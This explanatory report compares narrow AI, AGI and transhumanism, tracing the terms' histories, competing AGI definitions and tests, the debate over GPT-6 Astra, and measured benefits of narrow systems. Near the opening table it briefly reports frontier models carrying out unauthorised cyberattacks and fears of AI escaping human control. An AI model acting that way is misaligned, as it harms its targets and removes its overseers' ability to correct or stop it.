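# Narrow AI, artificial general intelligence and transhumanism: how they differ and what dangers each brings

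## What do the three terms mean?

Narrow AI is software built and tested for one task or one bounded domain, such as filtering spam or playing chess. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people on nearly all cognitive tasks, though researchers dispute the exact threshold. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome the biological limits on their bodies, minds and lifespans.

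Narrow AI and AGI are kinds of machine, whereas transhumanism is an aim that people hold for human beings. Jerome Glenn's *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a submission to the United Nations, describes a sequence of machines that runs from artificial narrow intelligence through AGI to artificial super intelligence. Transhumanism, including the hope of merging people with machines, is not a later stage in that sequence. Someone could accept every forecast about those machines and still want human beings left as they are, and a person who hopes that gene therapy will let them live to 150 need not have an opinion about AGI.

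| | Narrow AI | AGI | Transhumanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | How one task gets done | How much cognitive work still needs a person | The human body, mind or lifespan |
| Who acts | People, with the system as their tool | Possibly the system itself, over many steps | People, on themselves or their children |
| What exists in late 2026 | Systems in everyday use | General-purpose models; experts disagree on whether any of them is AGI | An organised movement, and some implants and drugs, mostly medical |
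| Typical hazard | Errors and misuse within the task | Systems that people can no longer correct or stop | Injury to the person altered; unequal access |

The AGI column is the most likely to go out of date. George Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports that OpenAI said AGI may have arrived or become imminent with the model it released on September 3, 2026, and that other researchers Musser interviewed disagreed. The danger in that column is also no longer entirely theoretical. In December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described frontier models that solve complex, multistep problems on their own and have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, raising fears of AI that evades human control altogether.

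### Narrow AI, and why it is not "weak" AI

A spam filter and the chess program on a phone work quite differently, and neither can do the other's job. The filter learns from messages that people have already marked as junk or not junk. It works out which words, senders and links turn up more often in the junk, then scores each new message and moves it to the junk folder if the score passes a set level. The chess program searches ahead through possible moves and replies, rates the positions at the end of each line, and plays the move that leads to the best of them.

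"Narrow" describes only a program's range, not its skill. A phone's chess program can beat the world champion but is useless for sorting mail. Musser gives the example of pocket calculators, which are superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else. In the opening chapter of *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel contrasted narrow AI with AGI, listing chess, medical diagnosis, driving, algebra and theorem-proving as examples of specialised areas. They granted that some narrow programs were extremely successful at what they did.

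The philosopher John Searle introduced the terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) to separate two claims about minds. On the weak view, the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets researchers state and test their hypotheses precisely. On the strong view, "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", and it literally understands things. Searle did not object to weak AI and wrote the paper to attack strong AI. Many writers use "weak AI" as a synonym for narrow AI and "strong AI" as a synonym for AGI, which is a mistake, or at least discards a useful distinction.

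Searle's attack is the thought experiment now known as the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to which others, based only on their shapes. He does not know that the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, even though he understands no Chinese. Since he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concluded that running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

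Some of Searle's critics replied that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and scratch paper, does understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system, Searle argued, but still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply were not persuaded, and the dispute remains unresolved.

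Searle used "strong AI" for the claim that a program has a mind, which is a separate question from how much the program can do. His target was software that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a reader will say no, although the story never states it. Schank's programs could give the same kind of answer because they held information about what usually happens in restaurants. Such software is extremely narrow, yet the claim that it literally understood the stories was a "strong AI" claim. Conversely, if a machine could do every job that people do, a follower of Searle could still consistently deny that it has a mind.

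Rainer Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, equated narrow AI with weak AI and AGI with strong AI, and described AGI as having consciousness, motivation and emotions. Rehak then placed every existing system, including large language models, "undoubtedly" in the narrow category. If AGI must be conscious by definition, a machine's abilities alone can never show that it is an AGI, so hearing that AGI does not exist would not help a reader who is worried about what machines can do. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the website of the US Marine Corps University, used "superintelligence", "AGI" and "strong AI" interchangeably for an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities. That usage leaves no term for a machine that is only as capable as a person.

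### Where "AGI" came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. Most of the paper concerns tiny self-replicating factories and the arms race they might set off, and it treats AI as a second possible source of the same danger. Gubrud argued that people have always limited the pace of military production because they tire, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars, and that a general replacement for the human brain would remove this limit.

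Gubrud defined advanced AGI as "AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can replace human intelligence in essentially any phase of industry or war, from running a mine to planning a battle. Such systems need not copy the brain or be conscious. Gubrud also reported an argument people make that humans might have to take on some "post-human form" to escape domination by machines, but did not include this in the definition.

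Hardly anyone picked the phrase up. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities, under the provisional title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Goertzel emailed friends for something better, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls not loving it tremendously. The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using at the time. Goertzel and Pennachin rejected it partly because Searle had already given it another meaning, and partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed a needless insult to programs like the chess computer Deep Blue. They learned of Gubrud's paper only some years afterwards. (Goertzel dates the book to 2005; the publisher, Springer, lists the hardcover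 of Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* as appearing on November 30, 2006.)

At the time, a small and unfashionable group used the phrase to describe its goal. Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that AGI had been the original goal of the whole AI field, but it had proved so hard that most researchers had moved to narrow problems, and working on it had come to look a bit like trying to build a perpetual motion machine. They defined AGI as a program that could solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of domains, and that controls itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". The second requirement brings back the question about minds that they chose the name to avoid. Gubrud's definition is more useful for thinking about danger, because we can find out whether a machine can run a factory without first settling whether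 it has thoughts or feelings.

The word "general" also overstates what AGI requires, which is a human's breadth and ability to learn new kinds of task, not the ability to solve every possible problem. Pennachin and Goertzel pointed out that human intelligence is itself not all that general. Most people are poor at estimating probabilities in the abstract but much better when the same problem comes up in a familiar social setting, because evolution shaped the brain for social life, vision and movement.

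Many systems now fall between the spam filter and AGI, and these are called general-purpose AI. A general-purpose model is one that people can use for many tasks it wasn't specifically built for. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are the main example. In their basic training, they learn to predict the next word in a passage of text. Doing this well takes a good deal of knowledge about the world, and the resulting model can draft a contract, debug a program or explain a blood test. These models fit Rehak's classification badly, because Rehak defines a narrow system as one that is useful only within the task area it was designed for. Whether the best of them already count as AGI depends on the test used. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived when machines acquired language, while Goertzel said that OpenAI's new model still lacked a creative spark.

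### Where "transhumanism" came from

The word "transhumanism" is older than the phrase "artificial intelligence". The Canadian philosopher William Douw Lighthall used it in a 1940 paper, fifteen years before John McCarthy named the field of AI in a proposal for a summer workshop. The biologist Julian Huxley, the first Director-General of UNESCO, made the word known. Histories of the movement still usually start with his short 1957 essay.

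In *Transhumanism*, Huxley defined the term as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Huxley wrote that most people develop only a small fraction of their mental and spiritual capacity, and that humanity could transcend itself as a species if it wished. Huxley's proposed means were better education, techniques for reaching spiritual experience, towns that are not ugly, and a population policy aimed at "quality of people, not mere quantity". The essay doesn't mention computers or implants. Huxley expected the result to be as different from present humans as present humans are from Peking man, a human ancestor who lived several hundred thousand years ago.

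*Julian Huxley and Transhumanism*, a web page on the history of the term, traces its modern sense to Max More and colleagues at the Extropy Institute. In 1990 More, a philosopher, defined transhumanism as a class of philosophies "that seek to guide us towards a posthuman condition". He kept the humanist respect for reason, science and progress, and added the expectation that technology would radically alter what a human life can be. A posthuman, in this sense, is a possible successor being whose capacities lie far outside the present human range. It might descend from people through many small alterations, and it would not have to be a machine. Huxley had envisaged people remaining human, and much of the later dispute about transhumanism concerns More's departure from that view.

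In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association to win recognition for transhumanism as a subject for science and public policy. The association adopted a revised Transhumanist Declaration in 2002 and renamed itself Humanity+ in 2008. The declaration supports the well-being of all sentient beings, including humans, posthumans, animals and any artificial intellects that might exist. That clause treats AI as something whose welfare might count, but does not propose building it.

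The association's definition of transhumanism combined two claims. The first is that technology could eliminate ageing and greatly enhance people's physical, intellectual and psychological capacities. The second is that this would be desirable, and that the technologies should be widely available. The first claim is a matter for biology and engineering, but the second is a value judgement that no experiment will settle. The definitions of narrow AI and AGI include no such judgement, so one can ask whether a machine is an AGI without having a view on whether it ought to exist.

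### Superintelligence, existential risk and longtermism

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human performance across nearly all cognitive domains. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good described such an "ultraintelligent machine" and suggested that it could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom, who co-founded the transhumanist association, brought the word "superintelligence" to a wide public with his 2014 book of that title. One reason people confuse transhumanism with worry about superintelligence is that Bostrom helped to lead the movement and to popularise the worry.

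The word "superintelligence" now has a second, official meaning in the United States. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they had written "Artificial Intelligence", on the grounds that the new term better captures the technology's promise, according to the text printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reported that the order covers the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI, so the new name includes narrow systems. Six days earlier, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) had reported a proposal in Congress to ban superintelligence, meaning one type of AI. Under the order's definition, that proposal would seem to ban narrow systems such as spam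 filters too. The AI researcher Stuart Russell compared the change to renaming biology "eternal life technologies", as quoted in Nautilus' *How Artificial Intelligence Got Its Name* (2026). This report uses the word in its older, technical sense.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be among the worst events in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if civilisation recovered. A worldwide tyranny that could never be overthrown might be one, even without killing everyone. The term came out of transhumanist circles, but a person can fear extinction without sharing transhumanist hopes.

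Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority today. Its supporters argue that future people matter as much as people alive now, and that there could be vastly more of them if humanity survives. Longtermists therefore tend to give great weight to existential risks, since extinction would prevent all of those future lives. A longtermist need not accept any particular forecast about AGI, or believe that people in the far future should be anything other than human.

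## How can a narrow system be told from a general one?

A spam filter is obviously narrow. Language models are harder to place, because people use them for thousands of tasks and the models do some of those tasks badly. One quick check is to give a system a job it wasn't built for. Aguirre (2025) points out in *Keep the Future Human* that developers have to retrain a narrow system for a new job, whereas a general-purpose system can learn new tasks while it is running.

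Aguirre also separates the two by how well people can predict what they will do. The programmers of a top chess engine can't predict its moves (if they could, they would play as well as it does), but they know it will only ever play chess. People can't be sure even what kinds of things a general-purpose model will do. OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, to produce text accurately, and it turned out to have abilities its trainers had neither predicted nor intended.

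Chatbots are general by both checks. Neither check establishes how general a machine must be, or how well it must perform, to count as AGI, and researchers have proposed several incompatible ways to decide.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

In 2007 Shane Legg, who had earlier suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, and Marcus Hutter defined the intelligence of any agent, human or machine, as a single number:

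Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, meaning a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. It takes in the agent's actions and gives back observations and rewards. A maze is an environment, and so is a game of chess.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
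- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's overall score.

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit of complexity, so simple environments count for far more than complicated ones. Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that collects the full reward in the 3-bit environment and nothing elsewhere scores 0.125. An agent that collects 60% of the reward in all three scores 0.6 × (0.25 + 0.125 + 0.031), or about 0.244, which is nearly double. The rules of chess take far more than 5 bits to write down, so a program that can only play chess scores close to zero however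 well it plays.

In the toy example, a specialist that masters only the 2-bit environment would score 0.25 and narrowly beat the generalist, so a high score doesn't guarantee breadth. A worse problem in practice is that no program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can work out a real system's exact score. K also varies with the choice of programming language. Legg and Hutter didn't set a score at which general intelligence begins, either. Their formula precisely defines one possible meaning of "more intelligent", but nobody can use it to determine whether a particular chatbot is an AGI.

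### Levels of performance

Legg later helped to write something easier to apply. Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and others at Google DeepMind, in *Levels of AGI* (2023), sorted systems by two separate properties, how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. These were some of their examples at the time:

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
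| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Online pieceworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early program that moved simulated blocks | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
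| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is in the bottom row and the ChatGPT of 2023 is near the top, but that doesn't make AlphaFold closer to AGI. It would stay in the narrow column even if it became ten times more accurate. A chatbot is already in the general column and can move down it by getting better at what it already does. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google made the same point to Musser about the first large language models, which were barely articulate but already general.

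To reach a level in the general column, a system must perform at that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues did not supply a fixed list of these tasks, so two people can place the same model in different rows.

### Ten abilities at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and as skilled at mental work as a well-educated person. It also lists the abilities involved, which it takes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed this theory over the past century by giving large numbers of people many different tests and working out which scores tend to rise and fall together. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones.

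The ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth 10%, and only 100% counts as AGI. Many of the tasks are easy for people. To test memory storage, an examiner might ask the system for the name of someone it met the day before. To test retrieval, the examiner asks what strategy Napoleon used to win a South African campaign that he never fought, and the system loses marks if it makes up an answer.

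GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 57%. Reasoning improved most, from 0 to 7 points out of 10, while mathematics rose from 4 to the full 10. Both models got zero for memory storage because neither could carry what it learned in one conversation into the next. Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only those two models on their website in August 2026, so newer models have no official score.

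A 100% score requires mastery of every ability on the list, which many educated adults don't have. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that equal weights are only one reasonable choice and that the total can mislead. A system could score 90% overall while scoring zero on memory storage, and it would be like a brilliant colleague with amnesia. The researchers recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

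Hendrycks and colleagues also give no credit for "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to hide a weakness. A model with no lasting memory can seem to remember a project if someone pastes all the old documents into its prompt. A model that recalls facts unreliably can look them up on the web. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, takes nearly the opposite view in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He thinks whether a system's memories sit inside the network or in a scratchpad of notes is a detail, provided that the system learns and adapts as its user would expect. People rely on notebooks too, which supports his view. But a notebook is not much use to someone who can't form memories, because they have to reread it from the beginning every morning, and this is roughly the problem that worries Hendrycks and colleagues.

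### Autonomy as a third axis

A system could score 100% on the ten abilities and still have little autonomy, doing nothing until someone typed a question. Aguirre therefore uses three axes: autonomy (how independently a system acts), generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do) and intelligence (how well it does them). His essay proposes banning systems that are high on all three.

AlphaFold is extremely intelligent within its one subject but has little autonomy or generality. A scientist submits a protein's sequence, and the program predicts a structure and stops. A driverless car has high autonomy, since it can finish a whole journey without a driver, but very little generality. Its intelligence is good enough for the streets it serves, although no car can yet drive everywhere in all conditions. A chatbot has high generality, and its intelligence ranges from poor to expert depending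 on the subject, but it has little autonomy because it waits for the next message. If a developer connects the same chatbot to a web browser and tells it to plan and book a holiday, it becomes much more autonomous, even though the underlying model hasn't changed.

Long tasks also require more reliability than short ones. Aguirre calculates that a system that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete a 20-step job only about half the time (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54). With 100 steps, the figure falls to about 5%. This assumes that the system never notices and repairs its own mistakes, but learning to do so is a large part of what makes an agent useful.

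Aguirre sets a much higher threshold for "full" AGI than Hendrycks and colleagues do. A full AGI would perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, without help. Aguirre concedes that no human has this kind of intelligence, and that only a large group of experts working together comes close. He calls systems that fall short "human-competitive" or "expert-competitive" general-purpose AI.

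### Are people still doing the adapting?

In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) disputes that language models have left the narrow category, arguing that making them bigger has only turned narrow intelligence into "broader narrow intelligence". Kriuk grants that large models cover an enormous range of tasks, but points out that a person usually has to write the prompt, choose which documents to supply, or set up more training for each new task. Kriuk considers these the same sort of decisions that engineers made when they built a separate program for every task, so the human "has been moved, not removed". Kriuk adds that a model can't change its own structure, so a language model will use the same fixed network even when the best tool for a problem is a decision tree, a simple chart of yes-or-no questions.

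The complaint about structure would also rule out human intelligence as general, because a human brain doesn't turn into a decision tree either. A person who needs a decision tree draws it or writes a program, and AI models can now do the same. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how OpenAI's September 2026 model played unfamiliar computer games when testers gave it a place to run code. In a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way around, then one for combat, another to model the guards' patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against what happened.

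Kriuk's point about prompts is stronger, but it applies less than it used to. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI's staff had spent much of 2026 painstakingly writing instructions to show their models how the company does things, and that some of these now make Astra perform worse. But people still choose the software around a model, and the dispute over Astra's test scores shows that this choice greatly affected its results.

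Joscha Bach, another early promoter of AGI, objects on grounds of efficiency. He told Musser that a truly intelligent machine wouldn't need to take in the whole internet. It would be more compact than a person and would learn and reason better, despite having read far less. By that standard, a model could do everything a person can and still fail because it needed too many examples to learn how.

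### What hangs on the definition

For several years, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI depended on the definition of AGI. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI in return for rights to its technology, but those rights did not extend to AGI. According to press reports that Hendrycks and colleagues cite, the two companies considered AGI to be an AI that could generate 100 billion dollars in profit, though Aguirre gives the figure as revenue. This is a poor test of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent, and a laboratory could build an AGI and give it away.

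In October 2025 the companies announced that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. By September 2026 they seem to have dropped the definition of AGI from their agreement. When Stratechery's interviewer said this to Brockman, he did not dispute it.

The choice of definition also moves forecasts by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, compare two answers from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work. Both dates may well prove too late, but since they come from the same survey, the 69-year gap between them came from the wording of the question.

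### Has AGI arrived?

People had been arguing for some time before Astra about whether AGI already exists. Earlier in 2026, Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that it does. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, expands on the reply they had published in the same journal. They object to treating success in the Turing test as evidence of AGI, as they say Chen's group did. In that test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Programs including Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a teenage boy, have passed versions of it by fooling gullible judges.

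More fundamentally, they argue that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. In 1964 psychologists reported that pigeons trained to pick out photographs with people in them could also do so with photographs they had never seen. This doesn't show that pigeons can reason abstractly. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe an experiment in which language models and people often gave news sources the same reliability ratings. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, however, people frequently lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to give confident answers.

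The news experiment is better evidence than the pigeons because overconfidence is a fault in what a system does, which researchers can measure and developers can try to fix. If the objection were only that the inner process differs from ours, no performance could answer it, and the debate would return to Searle's Chinese room argument. Quattrociocchi and colleagues are less convincing when they describe economic definitions of AGI as a recent dilution of the term. Gubrud's 1997 definition, the earliest known, was already about machines that could replace people in industry and war. They also rely on studies from 2023 to argue that AI can do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job, but those studies don't show what the models of late 2026 can do.

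OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and Brockman closed the launch with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Bauschard, 2026). Writing the next day in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard noted that this was a claim about how people might one day look back on the moment, and that OpenAI had not officially declared Astra to be an AGI. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman said that the model that crosses "most people's AGI threshold" might be the previous one, Astra or the next.

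Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived", according to The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*. Huang added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were about to come online. Because his company sells those chips, he is not the best judge of whether they have produced AGI. It was his second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Between the two announcements, he had dismissed the term as effectively meaningless, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*.

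Neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a threshold, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed a week after the launch. The society, an association of AGI researchers, found no generally accepted test, so it compared Astra's results with many of the tests researchers have proposed since Turing. These include Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and a list of ten very different tasks from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would take eight successes as strong evidence of generality. For some tests, including Turing's, the society had evidence only from earlier GPT models, and for others nobody had evaluated Astra directly.

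The AGI Society also warned against crediting one system with the achievements of another. Within days of the launch, OpenAI published a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had found the proof and that Astra had formalised and verified it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but not of how general Astra is.

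### 62.7% or 99.9%?

The most informative result for Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and reach it. ARC Prize, which runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games are meant to measure part of that. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. Earlier in 2026 the best models scored close to zero. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

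Astra's score depended on the software that connected it to the games. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and it scored 62.7% at the highest reasoning setting. A second set-up also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed the record when it grew too long. There, Astra scored 98.6% at the same setting, which is the fair comparison, and 99.9% at a lower one. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave only the 99.9%, with a footnote about the set-up.

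ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. It believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up, and by that standard 62.7% isn't enough. The higher score still seems the better comparison with people. The human players had no scratchpad, but they kept their train of thought between moves, while the standard set-up more or less erases Astra's. In the second set-up, Astra also learned faster than most of them, using fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels.

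Even so, ARC Prize wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the test, ARC Prize had said that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most of life lacks.

The claims have grown since. In November, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in business professor Ethan Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, assessed Anthropic's newest model against an unusually clear definition of AGI: an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. From a single prompt, Fable 5.2 worked out how to control a small keyboard that has no public instructions for doing so, and wrote six games for it. Asked to start a business, it screened 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues of a newsletter for equipment salespeople. Mollick judged it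 "almost" AGI because it is still much worse than people at important parts of many tasks.

On November 22, two days after an Anthropic researcher announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made together with Claude, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Driving is a physical skill, and Morris's and Hendrycks's groups deliberately leave physical skills out of their definitions. LeCun's point about learning time is harder to dismiss, because how fast a system learns is central to ARC Prize's definition.

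### One model, several verdicts

Astra is a good model for testing the definitions because so much information about it is public. OpenAI reports that it scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software; and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. The verdicts below come from applying each definition to results like these, and several are judgement calls.

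| Definition | Requirement | Is GPT-6 Astra an AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas, in Musser | Command of language, which opens up an unlimited range of tasks | Yes, and so were much earlier models |
| Morris and colleagues, Level 2 | As good as the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks | Probably, but the percentile comparisons are missing |
| ARC Prize | Any skill a human can acquire, learned as efficiently | Not shown outside games with fixed rules |
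| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks on all ten abilities | Probably not, because of memory |
| Aguirre, "full" AGI | Top-expert level at essentially all cognitive tasks, without help | No; "expert-competitive" at most |
| Kriuk | Adapts with no settings chosen by people, and forms its own goals | No; still narrow, though very broad |
| Legg and Hutter | None; the formula only ranks agents | No verdict possible |
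| Reported OpenAI–Microsoft clause | 100 billion dollars in profit | A question for accountants |

Much of the disagreement comes from how each definition treats uneven abilities. Astra is far better at mathematics than a well-educated adult, but this adds nothing to its score under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme. GPT-5 already had the full 10% for mathematics, and the scheme gives no extra credit that could make up for a gap elsewhere. A gap matters much less under Morris's scheme, which only requires a system to do well at most tasks. Aguirre allows hardly any gaps and also requires the level of top experts, so Astra's mathematics counts in its favour, but its 41.4% on professional work counts heavily against it.

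A system's score can depend heavily on one decision, such as what counts as long-term memory. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can keep notes when a session outgrows the amount of text it can hold at once, and can search earlier parts of the session. If those notes count, as Brockman would presumably argue, Astra earns some of the 10% for long-term memory, where GPT-5 scored zero. If they are a contortion, and Astra has no other lasting memory, it can't score above 90% however good it is at everything else.

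A government could decide what to do about Astra without settling whether it is an AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI and would matter just as much, such as a system that can engineer a pandemic pathogen or attack a power grid. OpenAI already rates Astra's hacking ability as "Critical" under its safety rules, and that rating doesn't depend on whether Astra is an AGI.

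## What harm can narrow AI do?

Narrow AI already does a lot of good, and in some fields researchers have measured how much. A protein is a long chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years, whereas AlphaFold predicts it from the order of the molecules in the chain. In a blind contest in 2020, entrants predicted shapes that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports that AlphaFold's median error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best entrant's was 2.8. DeepMind has since released predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins. Biologists still have to check the predictions that matter to them, but they no longer have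 to start without a good estimate of the shape.

Some of the strongest evidence in medicine comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two methods. In the standard method, two radiologists read each woman's scan. In the other, AI software marked suspicious areas and sorted the scans into those needing one reader and those needing two. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that the AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 for standard reading, and had 44% less reading to do.

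The researchers checked whether the software, while finding more cancers overall, led radiologists to miss dangerous ones. They counted "interval cancers", which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. That difference could easily be chance, but the result rules out a 20% increase, the limit the researchers had set in advance. They did not measure deaths, so nobody yet knows how many lives the extra detections save, or how many of the extra tumours would never have caused trouble.

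### Waymo's safety record

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. It counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 it estimates for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes that kill or seriously injure someone, its rate is 95% lower. The gap is widest at junctions, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes, compared with an estimated 404 for human drivers. It had 88 front-to-rear collisions, compared with an estimated 169, perhaps because a car can do less to avoid being hit from behind.

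These are the company's own figures, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, reached a similar result with earlier data. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The second figure is based on only 64 Waymo crashes. In Austin, where the sample was smallest, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human one.

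Some critics object that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with the average human-driven car, which may be old and have a distracted driver. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports their view that the figures mostly show that automatic emergency braking works. This is a good reason not to give the driving software all the credit, though pedestrians benefit either way. A more serious limit is that Waymo hasn't driven far enough for the figures to show much about deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only about three over the distance Waymo has covered.

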